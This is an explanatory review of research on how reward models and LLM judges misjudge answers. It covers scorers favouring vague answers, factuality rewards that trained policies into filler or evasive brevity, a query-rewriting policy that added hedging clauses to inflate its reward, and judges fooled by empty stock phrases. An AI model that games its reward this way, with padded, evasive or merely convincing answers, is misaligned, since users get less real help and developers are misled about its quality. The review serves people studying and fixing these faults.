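A reward model might favour a feature because the chosen answers in its training data contain more of it than the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of the Skywork pairs for this imbalance. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

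The study also measured the correlation between how much more of a feature one answer had and whether that answer won. On the rewritten pairs, people slightly disfavoured the features (average correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model moderately favoured them (+0.36). Both averages cover all five features, so neither is an estimate for vagueness. Length raises the model's average considerably, with a correlation of 0.67 for the model and −0.09 for people. Without length, the model's average would be about 0.28.

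The training data explain the reward models' preference for structure better than their preference for vagueness. Structure and jargon both correlated positively with the training labels. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the labels as with human choices on the rewritten pairs, where people tended to choose the specific version. So the reward models probably did not learn to favour vagueness directly from a preference in their labels. They may have learned it from other features that often come with vague text.

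This part of the analysis is also rather rough. GPT-4o labelled each training answer as containing vagueness or not, without being given a definition of the term. It labelled specificity separately, so the same answer could count as both vague and specific.

### Repairing the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, adding altered examples to the training data to break the link between a feature and the label. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to be vague. The original chosen answer kept its label. For the chicken question, the new pair might have "74 °C at the thickest part" as the chosen answer and "Chicken should reach a suitable temperature" as the rejected one. The team fine-tuned each reward model on 1,000 such pairs.

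Miscalibration on vagueness fell by 22.7 percentage points (95% interval 9.4 to 36.0), and skew fell by 29.8 points, to about 31%. The interval is wide because the test had only 100 pairs, but even its lower end would be a useful improvement. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The repaired models still disagreed with the human majority on about three in ten pairs.

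The same method didn't help with every feature. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both changes are well within the margin of error, but there is a plausible reason for them. The reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, so training them to favour the features less would have moved them away from human preferences. A developer should therefore measure the human preference before correcting a scorer, since a high skew alone doesn't show that a correction is needed.

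Another version combined 500 examples each for length, jargon and vagueness. It reduced vagueness skew from about 61% to 38.5% and miscalibration by 17.9 points. Jargon skew fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure, while the RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%.

The repair may work less well on vague answers from other sources. GPT-4o produced the vague text for both training and testing, apparently with the same instruction. A reward model could learn to recognise the stock phrases this instruction produces, such as "multifaceted", without checking whether an answer contains the detail the question calls for. A test on vague answers from a policy that wasn't told to be vague would be more convincing. RewardBench doesn't test for this problem, because it measures general quality and, by the study's own account, gives only a coarse picture of a scorer's usefulness.

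### Other explanations for the result

The most serious doubt about the main test is that the models may have chosen the vague answer for its formatting. They strongly prefer structure, and in the published example the vague answer is a bulleted list with eight headings while the specific answer is ordinary prose. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also found strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in many widely used preference models, including GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models.

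Double rewriting would not remove this problem. It cancels only the changes that GPT-4o makes in both directions, such as correcting typos. Formatting differs by direction, because GPT-4o is likely to write a list when told to mention many topics and prose when told to develop one. This breaks the first of the two assumptions behind the method.

Formatting could have a large effect. Suppose 40 of the 100 vague versions were lists, and a reward model chose 36 of those because of the formatting. If it chose the vague version in 61% of all pairs, it would have done so in only 25 of the other 60, or 42%. It would then choose the specific answer more often when formatting was equal. It would still misjudge the pairs with lists, but the remedy would be to correct its preference for formatting. Repeating the test with both versions as plain paragraphs would show how much of the preference for vague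 answers remains.

The vague version in each pair also covers more topics than the specific version, which concentrates on one. A question about how a whole research community has studied something is partly a request for an overview, so an answer about one line of work could reasonably seem incomplete. The labellers usually preferred depth anyway, but a scorer that chose the broader answer may have been rewarding coverage more than vagueness. A cleaner pair would cover the same topics in both versions and remove the detail from one.

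Another weakness is that the authors labelled the vagueness pairs themselves. They knew what the study was about, and a vague version written to this recipe is easy to recognise. Outside experts might have been more tolerant of the broad answers. Their labelling doesn't affect the skew of 61%, which involves no human labels, but it does affect the miscalibration and the comparison with people, which are the more important results.

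All the questions came from NLP research, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to medicine, law or everyday advice. Language models have arguably seen a great deal of survey-style text about NLP, in which broad statements about "methodologies" and "challenges" are normal.

The four reward models share training data, so they are not independent evidence either. That data includes pairs from *OffsetBias* (2024), which trained evaluators to resist answers that look good for superficial reasons. One of its targets was a preference for concrete detail. In its example about exercise and mental health, several judges wrongly chose an answer because it cited a specific study. Training on such pairs could plausibly make a reward model penalise detail too heavily. Reber and colleagues found a hint of similar overcorrection in a reward model designed to remove several biases, which may have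 ended up penalising complexity. Nobody has shown that this happened with the four Skywork models, but reward models trained on other data might favour vagueness less.

### Evidence from newer scorers

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the vagueness test on newer scorers. Recent work on bias has mostly tested for other faults. Fein and colleagues, for example, included three second-generation Skywork reward models, but the penalty they found was on hedges. The audit prompt in *BiasReducer* (2026) covers sycophancy, unsupported confidence and unnecessary length. Unnecessary length includes "filler, or elaboration that adds no information", which would catch some long vague answers but not short ones.

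The nearest recent test looked for the opposite fault, a preference for concrete detail in a worse answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, began with pairs of answers that people had ranked. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed concrete detail from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the better answer was still better, which left 362 pairs. The team made similar pairs for other features, including attractive formatting. They report the share of a scorer's originally correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting:

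| Scorer | Added detail | Added formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B, first generation | 18.3% | 46.8% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, second generation | 7.9% | 20.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, second generation | 7.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 22.1% |
| Auto-J 13B, a fine-tuned judge | 75.1% | 61.9% |

The first-generation Skywork model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also in the vagueness test. Formatting misled both far more often than detail did, which makes formatting a more credible explanation for the vagueness result. The second-generation Skywork models were less than half as susceptible to formatting as the first-generation one. If formatting caused much of the apparent preference for vagueness, the newer models should show less of that preference.

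In this test the right choice is always the answer with less concrete detail, so a scorer that favoured vagueness would do well. The low figures for detail therefore don't show that a scorer treats vague answers fairly. The high figure for Auto-J suggests that some judges have the opposite problem and reward detail even when it is wrong or irrelevant. Training such a judge simply to prefer specific answers would make the problem worse.

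## Why a vague answer can earn a higher score

The labels that reward models learn from don't seem to favour vague answers directly, so a preference for them probably has another source. It could arise because broad claims are hard to prove false, because annotators may overlook errors in them, or because an answer that covers several readings of a request can get credit for each. The first explanation has by far the best evidence, but most of it comes from scorers built to check facts, which work differently from the reward models in the vagueness test.

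### Broad claims are harder to prove false

If one claim implies another, the second is at least as likely to be true. "The hospital opened in 1736" implies "the hospital opened in the 1730s", which implies "the hospital is very old". Each step gives the reader less information and lowers the risk of error.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) measured this effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. It rewrote a model's answers to cover more and more of the responses the model might have given. The broader the answers became, the more often they were correct. But the study changed the SimpleQA grading prompt so that answers wouldn't lose marks for being less specific than the reference. There is no reason to expect broader answers to score higher when the grading requires the detail in the reference.

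Automatic fact-checkers split longer answers into separate claims and look for evidence for each one. Factual precision is the share of claims that have support. Suppose a user asks about the history of a hospital. A specific answer contains ten claims about dates, founders and buildings, and the checker finds support for eight, so its precision is 0.8. A vague answer contains three claims: the hospital has a long history, serves its community and offers many kinds of care. The checker finds support for all three, so the vague answer scores 1.0, although the reader learns almost nothing from it.

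Adding a claim raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. If the policy assigns a 90% probability to the opening date, adding it to the vague answer lowers the answer's expected precision from 1.0 to 0.975.

An all-or-nothing reward is even harsher. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models with a reward that gave 1 for accuracy if every claim in a long answer was supported, and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with three claims earns the reward 86% of the time, compared with 60% for ten claims and 36% for twenty.

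The team deducted up to 0.2 for answers with little information, but this may not be enough. In the same example, the three-claim answer still has an expected score of 0.66 after the full deduction, while a ten-claim answer informative enough to avoid any deduction has an expected score of 0.60. Both models learned to make fewer claims. Wang and colleagues describe overly brief or uninformative answers as a common failure in their experiments, and call them an evasive strategy.

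They tried two other remedies. One rewarded the new answer when an LLM judge rated it more informative than the original model's answer. This hardly increased the number of claims, possibly because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge rated shorter answers higher. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It produced longer answers, but they were the least accurate of all.

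### What a reward for detail changes

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested a more elaborate reward at Meta. For an answer with T claims, of which S have support, it is

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

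The hospital example shows how the ranking changes. The last column adds 20 true statements about hospitals in general to the vague answer.

| Reward | Specific, 8 of 10 | Vague, 3 of 3 | Vague with padding, 23 of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain precision, S / T | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S / (T + 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus detail with λ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| The same, plus detail with λ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.28 |

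The specific answer overtakes the short vague one when λ is large enough for its extra facts to make up for its lower precision:

λ > (0.750 − 0.727) / (log 9 − log 4) ≈ 0.028

If plain precision replaced the first term, λ would have to exceed about 0.25. But the padded answer beats the specific one at every setting in the table, because a general truth about hospitals counts as much as this hospital's founding date. A reward for detail therefore discourages short vague answers but encourages long vague ones. The relevance term helps only if its weight is large enough. With μ at 0.1 and no reward for detail, the specific answer could reach 0.83 if the judge preferred it, which is still below 0.96.

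*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a simpler rule that adds 1 for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed ε for every claim. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being correct exceeds ε, whatever else the answer contains. The specific answer scores 8 − 10ε and the vague one 3 − 3ε, so the specific answer scores higher if ε is below about 0.71. Padding would still add 1 − ε per claim, but an answer that falls below a set threshold for relevance, verifiability or faithfulness gets −1 overall.

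### What models learned from these rewards

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different versions of their reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The fact-checking tool VeriScore extracted claims from each answer and checked them against web search results. The win rate is how often GPT-4o picked the trained model's answer over the original model's.

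| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

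Compared with rewarding precision alone, rewarding detail as well improved both measures of factuality, but GPT-4o judged the answers worse. The team read the answers and found that the model had inflated both measures with general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. They don't report how many, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from such statements. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed facts about immigration law.

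The relevance term largely fixed this, but raising λ to 0.1 brought the problem back. GPT-4o marked these answers down, which is encouraging because it had shown some preference for vague answers in the earlier test. However, it was comparing them with answers full of concrete detail, nearly half of it unsupported, and may have preferred those answers for that detail. Off-topic statements are also probably easier to notice than vague ones on the right topic.

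The precision-only result does not fit the simplest version of the argument well. Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding factuality alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed, but in this comparison the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The extra 1 in the denominator favours longer answers, but with 40 claims it changes the score by only about 2%, so it explains little of the increase.

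An earlier stage of the same project did reduce detail. The team used rejection sampling, generating ten answers to each prompt and scoring them by precision. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell to 17.5 per answer. This stage also taught the model to reason at length before answering, so selecting for precision may not be the only cause.

A count of supported claims is a poor measure of specificity. One trained model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York gives its address and founding year, but also mentions "significant transformations" and a broad range of medical specialties. VeriScore can count vague statements like the last two as supported claims, although they would be true of almost any old hospital.

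### Filler and brevity in a reproduction study

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the same Llama model with five published methods, including the one from Meta. They call a claim "filler" if it has support but doesn't address the prompt. About two fifths of the long answers contained filler with every method except one, whose answers were too short to contain much content.

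Under the Meta reward, answers with more filler scored higher. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and soil. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of a maximum just under 1. That model was trained without the relevance term, but the reward also rose with filler in a second run that included that term, because relevance could add at most 0.1.

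So the reward gives credit for filler, but training may not have caused the filler. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the biographies, the number of supported claims per answer fell from 12.0 to 10.6 for the untrained model and from 10.1 to 9.0 for the trained one. On more general questions, it fell by 4.0 for the untrained model and 4.4 for the trained one. The training run was about a tenth as long as the original run, and the reward barely changed, so a full run might have produced more filler.

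The amount of filler is also uncertain, because the irrelevance labels came from a language model. Two of the study's authors checked a sample of them by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of those labels, so the estimate of two fifths is probably too high.

The same check suggests another reason specific claims are risky. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it often rejected claims that had support. A true claim also counts as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. This probably happens more often with obscure details than with broad statements, for which evidence is easier to find, but the study didn't compare the two.

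FAITH, another of the five methods, produced biographies that averaged three words. Its reward model learned from labels that count an answer as correct if it forms part of the reference answer, so "1736" would pass where the reference gives the full date. Amatya and colleagues say that this reward credits brevity, but they are more cautious in their appendix. Biographies had already shrunk from 274 words to three during earlier fine-tuning on short answers, and they stayed that length during reinforcement learning, so the reward may have failed to correct the brevity more than it caused it.

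These tiny biographies averaged only 0.4 supported claims each, but they had the highest precision of any method, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. On more general questions, FAITH scored only 10.1%, because an answer with no claims counted as zero. Leaving those answers out raises the figure to 78.1%. The score for extremely short answers can therefore be very low or very high, depending on how the scorer treats an empty answer.

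### Annotators may miss errors in broad statements

The second explanation is that people who label preference pairs can find mistakes more easily in specific answers than in vague ones. An annotator can look up a date or a dose and find that it is wrong, but "treatment depends on several factors" contains nothing to look up. If annotators reject answers in which they find a mistake, specific answers will lose some comparisons that vague ones would win.

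Suppose an answer contains ten details, each with a 95% chance of being right. There is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. If annotators notice a mistake in half of those flawed answers, and prefer a vague answer only when they do, the vague answer wins 20% of the time. Annotators would still clearly prefer detail overall, but that preference could reverse in difficult subjects, where models make more mistakes. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to score vague answers higher in those subjects.

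This is only a hypothesis, since no study appears to have measured whether annotators catch fewer errors in vague answers than in specific ones. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 to verify one long answer by hand, which indirectly suggests that annotators seldom check everything. Checking is also hard. In the reproduction study, the two people who judged whether web evidence supported a claim agreed only 78% of the time.

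Careless annotators could equally favor specific answers, because someone who checks nothing may be impressed by precise dates and names, including invented ones. The hypothesis holds only if annotators check enough to punish errors but don't also punish missing detail. The evidence so far gives it little support, because people usually chose the specific answer in the vagueness test, and the correlations in the training labels were consistent with that preference. LLM judges might favor vague answers if they reward what sounds plausible, since a broad statement rarely sounds wrong.

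### Covering several readings of a request

A request often has more than one possible meaning, and an answer that touches on all of them may match whichever one the scorer checks for. The clearest reported case is in *CoRe* (Wen, Sun et al., 2026), which describes a language model at TikTok that rewrites search queries people type just after watching a video. The system uses the video to work out what the person probably wants.

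There is no correct rewrite to compare with, so the reward comes from the relevance model that ranks videos in the live system. It scores the rewritten query against videos that users tended to click, videos that they tended to ignore, and a few random ones:

reward = (clicked^1.1 / ignored) × (clicked / random)^0.05

Each word stands for the average relevance score of the group it names. If a change to the query raises the score for clicked videos by 5% and doesn't change the others, the reward rises by about 6%.

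During a pilot, the policy began adding clauses that named several things the user might have meant. Wen and colleagues call these hedging clauses, although they list alternatives rather than express doubt. The relevance model slightly favoured texts that shared words with the query. Clicked videos tended to cover more of the possible meanings than ignored ones, so the extra words raised the scores of clicked videos and left those of ignored videos almost unchanged.

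The system also cut rewrites off at 30 tokens before scoring them, so the reward couldn't reflect whether a rewrite had run over the limit. The reward and related measures kept improving while the rewrites grew longer. The team noticed the problem only because they tracked average length and how often rewrites hit the limit.

Small penalties for length and for hitting the length limit together took about 3% off the reward of a rewrite that ran over. Two models were trained on the same week of data, one with the penalties and one without. With the penalties, average length was 22.9 tokens instead of 27.6, and 38% of rewrites hit the limit instead of 82%.

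However, the average score for clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394 with the penalty. If the extra meanings had simply been raising this score, removing them should have lowered it. The policy may have kept adding words after they stopped helping, or the explanation may be incomplete. It rests on the engineers' inspection of the rewrites, and they don't report a test that adds meanings one at a time.

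A search query is also very different from an answer, so the extension to assistants is only a suggestion. Suppose a user asks an assistant "How long should I cook chicken?", which could equally well mean roasting, frying or boiling. A scorer gives a specific answer about roasting 0.9 if it interprets the question that way and 0.1 if it doesn't. It gives an answer that says a little about all three methods 0.5 under any interpretation. The specific answer averages 0.37, so the broad one scores higher. If the conversation makes it 90% likely that the user means roasting, the specific answer averages 0.82 and scores higher than the broad one.

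Covering several meanings is therefore reasonable when the request is ambiguous and the answer gives useful detail for each. It becomes a fault when the scorer rewards mentioning a meaning without answering it, or ignores context that makes clear what the user wants. Rewarding coverage may also have raised the scores of the vague answers in the earlier test.

### When less detail is the right response

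When a model can't give a detail reliably, its answer should omit the detail or express uncertainty. In the Bellevue example, the trained model's answer was less specific than the original Llama model's and clearly better. The original model invented a number of annual emergency department visits and a year and founder for the psychiatric ward. It also listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left these out and wrote only that the emergency department was among the busiest in the city and that the hospital had a notable history in psychiatry.

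Some researchers have deliberately made scorers cautious for this reason. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models to predict whether answers were correct, to study what reward models do when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. The models came to predict high rewards for unfamiliar answers in general if the unfamiliar answers in the training data were all correct, and low rewards if they were all wrong.

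Kang and colleagues found that overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones. This makes sense because a policy will repeat false claims that score high and avoid those that score low. They therefore designed conservative reward models, which avoid overestimating the reward for unfamiliar material. In training on biographies and on book and film plots, models trained with conservative reward models gave factual answers more reliably than those trained with standard ones.

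A conservative reward model gives unfamiliar details low scores whether or not they are true, so a policy that could state such a detail correctly scores higher by leaving it out. A design that prevents made-up details could therefore encourage vague answers on the subjects the reward model covers least well. Rewards for abstaining involve a similar trade-off.

A policy should also avoid being too cautious. Suppose it is 60% sure that a hospital opened in 1736 and 95% sure that it opened in the 1730s. The last two columns use invented values for how much each statement is worth to a reader if it is true.

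| Statement | Chance of being true | Value if true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1736." | 60% | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "It opened in the 1730s." | 95% | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| "It has a long history." | 100% | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The decade is the best choice for the reader, but a reward for precision alone favours "It has a long history". *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) proposes choosing, for each claim, the most specific wording that the evidence justifies. It warns that people could misuse the method to make weak systems look trustworthy through vagueness alone, so it recommends reporting both how much specificity an answer keeps and how many of its claims have support.

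Leaving out detail becomes evasion when the policy could have given the detail reliably, or when the answer hides the fact that the policy doesn't know. Claim counts can help to tell caution from evasion. The results that Wang and colleagues report for one of their models, Qwen3-4B, work out to these averages per answer, before and after training:

| Test | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
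|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| General long answers | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, the model dropped most of its unsupported claims and made slightly more supported ones, as good caution should. On general questions, it made six fewer supported claims and only about two fewer unsupported ones. The result on document questions is the most suspicious, because the model was given the facts and still left out nearly half of the supported claims it used to make. The second model, MiMo-7B, made fewer supported claims on all three tests. Some of the missing claims may have been unnecessary, so someone would have to read the answers to know whether they still included what the questions called for.

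## How often scorers accept bad answers

To estimate how much harm a scorer will do in training, a developer needs to know how often it accepts bad answers. Most published error rates cover wrong or empty answers rather than vague ones. Studies also use similar names for different rates, and a scorer can do very well on one and poorly on another.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Suppose a scorer reads 1,000 answers, of which 700 are good and 300 are bad. It accepts 90% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. A table of its verdicts, known as a confusion matrix, has four cells:

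| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 630 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 690 |
| Rejected | 70 (false negatives) | 240 (true negatives) | 310 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

People often confuse three figures that all start from the 60 false positives:

- The false-positive rate is the share of all bad answers that the scorer accepts: 60 / 300, or 20%.
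- The share of accepted answers that are bad is 60 / 690, or 8.7%.
- The share of errors that are false positives is 60 / 130, or 46%.

The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the scorer accepts, so it doesn't depend on how many bad answers there are. The share of accepted answers that are bad matters most to a developer who fine-tunes a policy on the answers the scorer accepts. The share of errors that are false positives shows only whether the scorer more often accepts bad answers or rejects good ones. It would be 100% for a scorer whose only mistake in a million verdicts was a false positive. Some studies also report false positives as a share of all verdicts, which is only 6% here.

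Now suppose training makes the policy worse, so that 60% of its answers are bad, while the scorer stays the same. Out of 1,000 answers, the scorer accepts 120 of the 600 bad ones and 360 of the 400 good ones, so 120 of the 480 accepted answers are bad.

| | 30% of answers bad | 60% of answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Accepted answers that are bad | 8.7% | 25% |
| Errors that are false positives | 46% | 75% |
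| Verdicts that are correct | 87% | 84% |

A developer who watched only the scorer's overall accuracy would see it fall by three points, while the share of bad answers in the accepted data nearly tripled. In general, if b is the share of answers that are bad, F the false-positive rate and T the share of good answers that the scorer accepts, then

share of accepted answers that are bad = bF / (bF + (1 − b)T)

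Moving the scorer to harder questions, on which the policy makes more mistakes, would have the same effect as the training in this example.

Many papers report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are good (91.3% in the first case), and recall is the share of good answers that the scorer accepts (90%). Wang and colleagues say that reward models trained on human preferences are prone to low precision because they reward features such as length or agreement with the user. Verifiers that compare an answer with a reference tend to have low recall. For example, they may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours".

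### Moving the acceptance threshold

Many scorers output a number, and the developer chooses the score above which an answer counts as good. Raising this threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In this invented example, the scorer reads the same 700 good and 300 bad answers:

| Threshold | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Accepted answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
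| 0.3 | 40% | 3% | 15.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 8.7% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 30% | 3.0% |

In the arithmetic experiments with planted faults, wrongly accepting answers did more damage than wrongly rejecting them, which is a reason to prefer the strict threshold. But few answers to hard questions may pass a strict threshold, so the policy would learn little about those questions.

Raising the threshold helps only if bad answers tend to score lower than good ones. In an earlier example, a scorer rated a vague answer about exercise at 1.2 and a specific one at 0.4. A threshold of 1.0 would accept the vague answer and reject the specific one, and no threshold would accept only the specific one. Because a reward model's scores aren't comparable between prompts, the same threshold may also be strict on some questions and lenient on others.

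The wording of an LLM judge's prompt can act as its threshold for accepting answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Llama model judge computer programs under two prompts. Under the strict prompt it accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10% of the right ones. Under a more balanced prompt it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the right ones. The second prompt made the judge much more lenient, but the judge could hardly tell right programs from wrong ones under either prompt.

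### When the scorer only compares two answers

A scorer that picks the better of two answers judges them only relative to each other, so a false positive means that it ranks the worse answer above the better one. The same mistake is also a false negative, because it ranks the better answer too low, so a single error rate covers both.

A scorer can correctly pick the better of two answers and still pick a bad one. Suppose one answer to the question about cooking chicken gives 55 °C and the other recommends "a suitable temperature". The vague answer is arguably better, because it is less likely to make anyone ill. A scorer that prefers it makes no error, but training on the resulting preference pair still rewards a vague answer.

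The error rate also depends heavily on the pairs in the test, since ranking a good answer above nonsense is easier than ranking it above a slightly worse answer. And an error rate from comparisons doesn't measure how often a scorer accepts bad answers, because a scorer might score the specific answer higher in every pair and still accept the vague one when it appears alone.

### Judges that accept empty answers

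Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judges often accept answers with no content, which should be the easiest kind to reject. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, usually a stock phrase that introduced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept rewarding them.

The team then tested ten such answers, including punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, on five sets of questions. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and one of the empty answers, and decided whether the two answers matched. All the empty answers were bad, so the share that a judge accepted is its false-positive rate on this kind of answer.

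Averaged over all questions and phrases, the acceptance rate was 6% for OpenAI's o1, 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 15% for GPT-4o, 67% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 81% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The rate varied a lot across questions and phrases. On one set of school mathematics questions, GPT-4o accepted one stock phrase more than half the time.

These failures would be hard to predict from a test on ordinary answers. The large Qwen model accepted two thirds of empty answers, yet on ordinary answers it agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the best judges did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

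Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average rate of accepting bad answers from 67% to 51% for the large Qwen model, but raised it from 13% to 40% for a smaller one. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference, cut the large model's rate on school mathematics from 88% to zero, possibly because the judge had sometimes checked whether the reference answered the question and overlooked the response. On general reasoning questions, the same change reduced the rate only from 62% to 50%.

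Training worked better. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A small Qwen model accepted 13% of the empty answers before training, 1.1% after training on the ordinary examples alone, and 0.1% after training on the combined set. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training in checking answers.

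Those first sentences resemble vague answers more closely than a punctuation mark does. A typical one states that the problem requires finding two sets and their intersection, which is true and on topic but contains no result. However, the researchers used these sentences only for training and did not report how often existing judges accept them.

### Judges without a reference answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how often a weaker model, judging a stronger model's answers, accepts wrong ones. It tested three pairs of models on programming problems and two pairs on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judges had no reference answers or test results. Each judge worked in four formats, which differed in whether it also saw the stronger model's defence of its answer and a critic's views.

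False positives made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 settings. The six exceptions were all four formats with the weakest judge and two puzzle settings in which judges saw only the answers. These percentages understate the judges' lean towards acceptance, because roughly 60% to 74% of the answers were right, which gave judges more opportunities to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one.

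This figure doesn't show how many wrong answers a judge accepted. The study also reports changes in the "false positive rate", but its numbers are shares of all verdicts. Dividing them by the share of wrong answers gives the false-positive rate as defined above. The conversions below are approximate because the share of wrong answers comes from the debate runs and the number of questions varied slightly between formats.

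| Judge and task | Format | False positives, share of all verdicts | False-positive rate | Accepted answers that are wrong | Errors that are false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | Defence only | 18.3% | 49% | 23% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | Debate with a critic | 8.3% | 22% | 12% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | Defence only | 16.0% | 61% | 19% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | Debate with a critic | 8.7% | 33% | 11% | 72% |
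| gpt-oss-20B, programs | Defence only | 13.5% | 42% | 18% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-20B, programs | Debate with a critic | 13.5% | 42% | 17% | 80% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the critic more than halved the false-positive rate. It also eliminated the false negatives, so the share of errors that were false positives rose from 96% to 100%. Mistaking that share for the false-positive rate would wrongly suggest that the critic made the judge more lenient.

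The critic helped in three of the five pairs. In one programming task, the Qwen judge approved a faulty program after working through the sample inputs and one trivial case. When a critic pointed out that the program's lower limit was wrong, the judge devised a new input and found the fault. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the critic made no difference and was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That judge also checked fewer answers itself when a critic was present.

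The instructions may partly explain the lean towards acceptance. Under the main prompt, the programming judges had to favour "correct" when in doubt, and could reject a program only if they could give a concrete input on which it failed. This rule is sensible for code, but a similar rule for open-ended questions would probably let vague answers through, because a broad statement seldom fails on a concrete case.

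### Making the judge answer first

Zhou studied training a model on its own judgments of its answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote several answers to each school mathematics question and judged them without a reference answer. It then trained with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning, and tracked true accuracy with an exact-match check hidden from the judge.

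Before training, the judge accepted 72% of the answers, although only 21% were right. After two rounds, it accepted 94%, and 20% were right. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, but they became more convincing. On a subset of 128 questions, the original judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. In the 1,000-answer example, by contrast, the scorer's false-positive rate stayed fixed while bad answers became more common.

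A panel of judges also accepted many wrong answers. Zhou ran judges from three model families on the trained policy's answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. In the training run with the mildest result, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers. It would have accepted about 47% if the judges had erred independently.

Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer when uncertain, but the false-positive rate on the 128 questions was still 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The judge could see the policy's answer throughout. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, meaning the judge accepted about one of roughly 90 wrong answers.

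The sample is small, but a larger test supports the result. The judge worked out its own answer to each of the 1,319 test questions without seeing the policy's answer, and the verdict again depended on an exact match between the two. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

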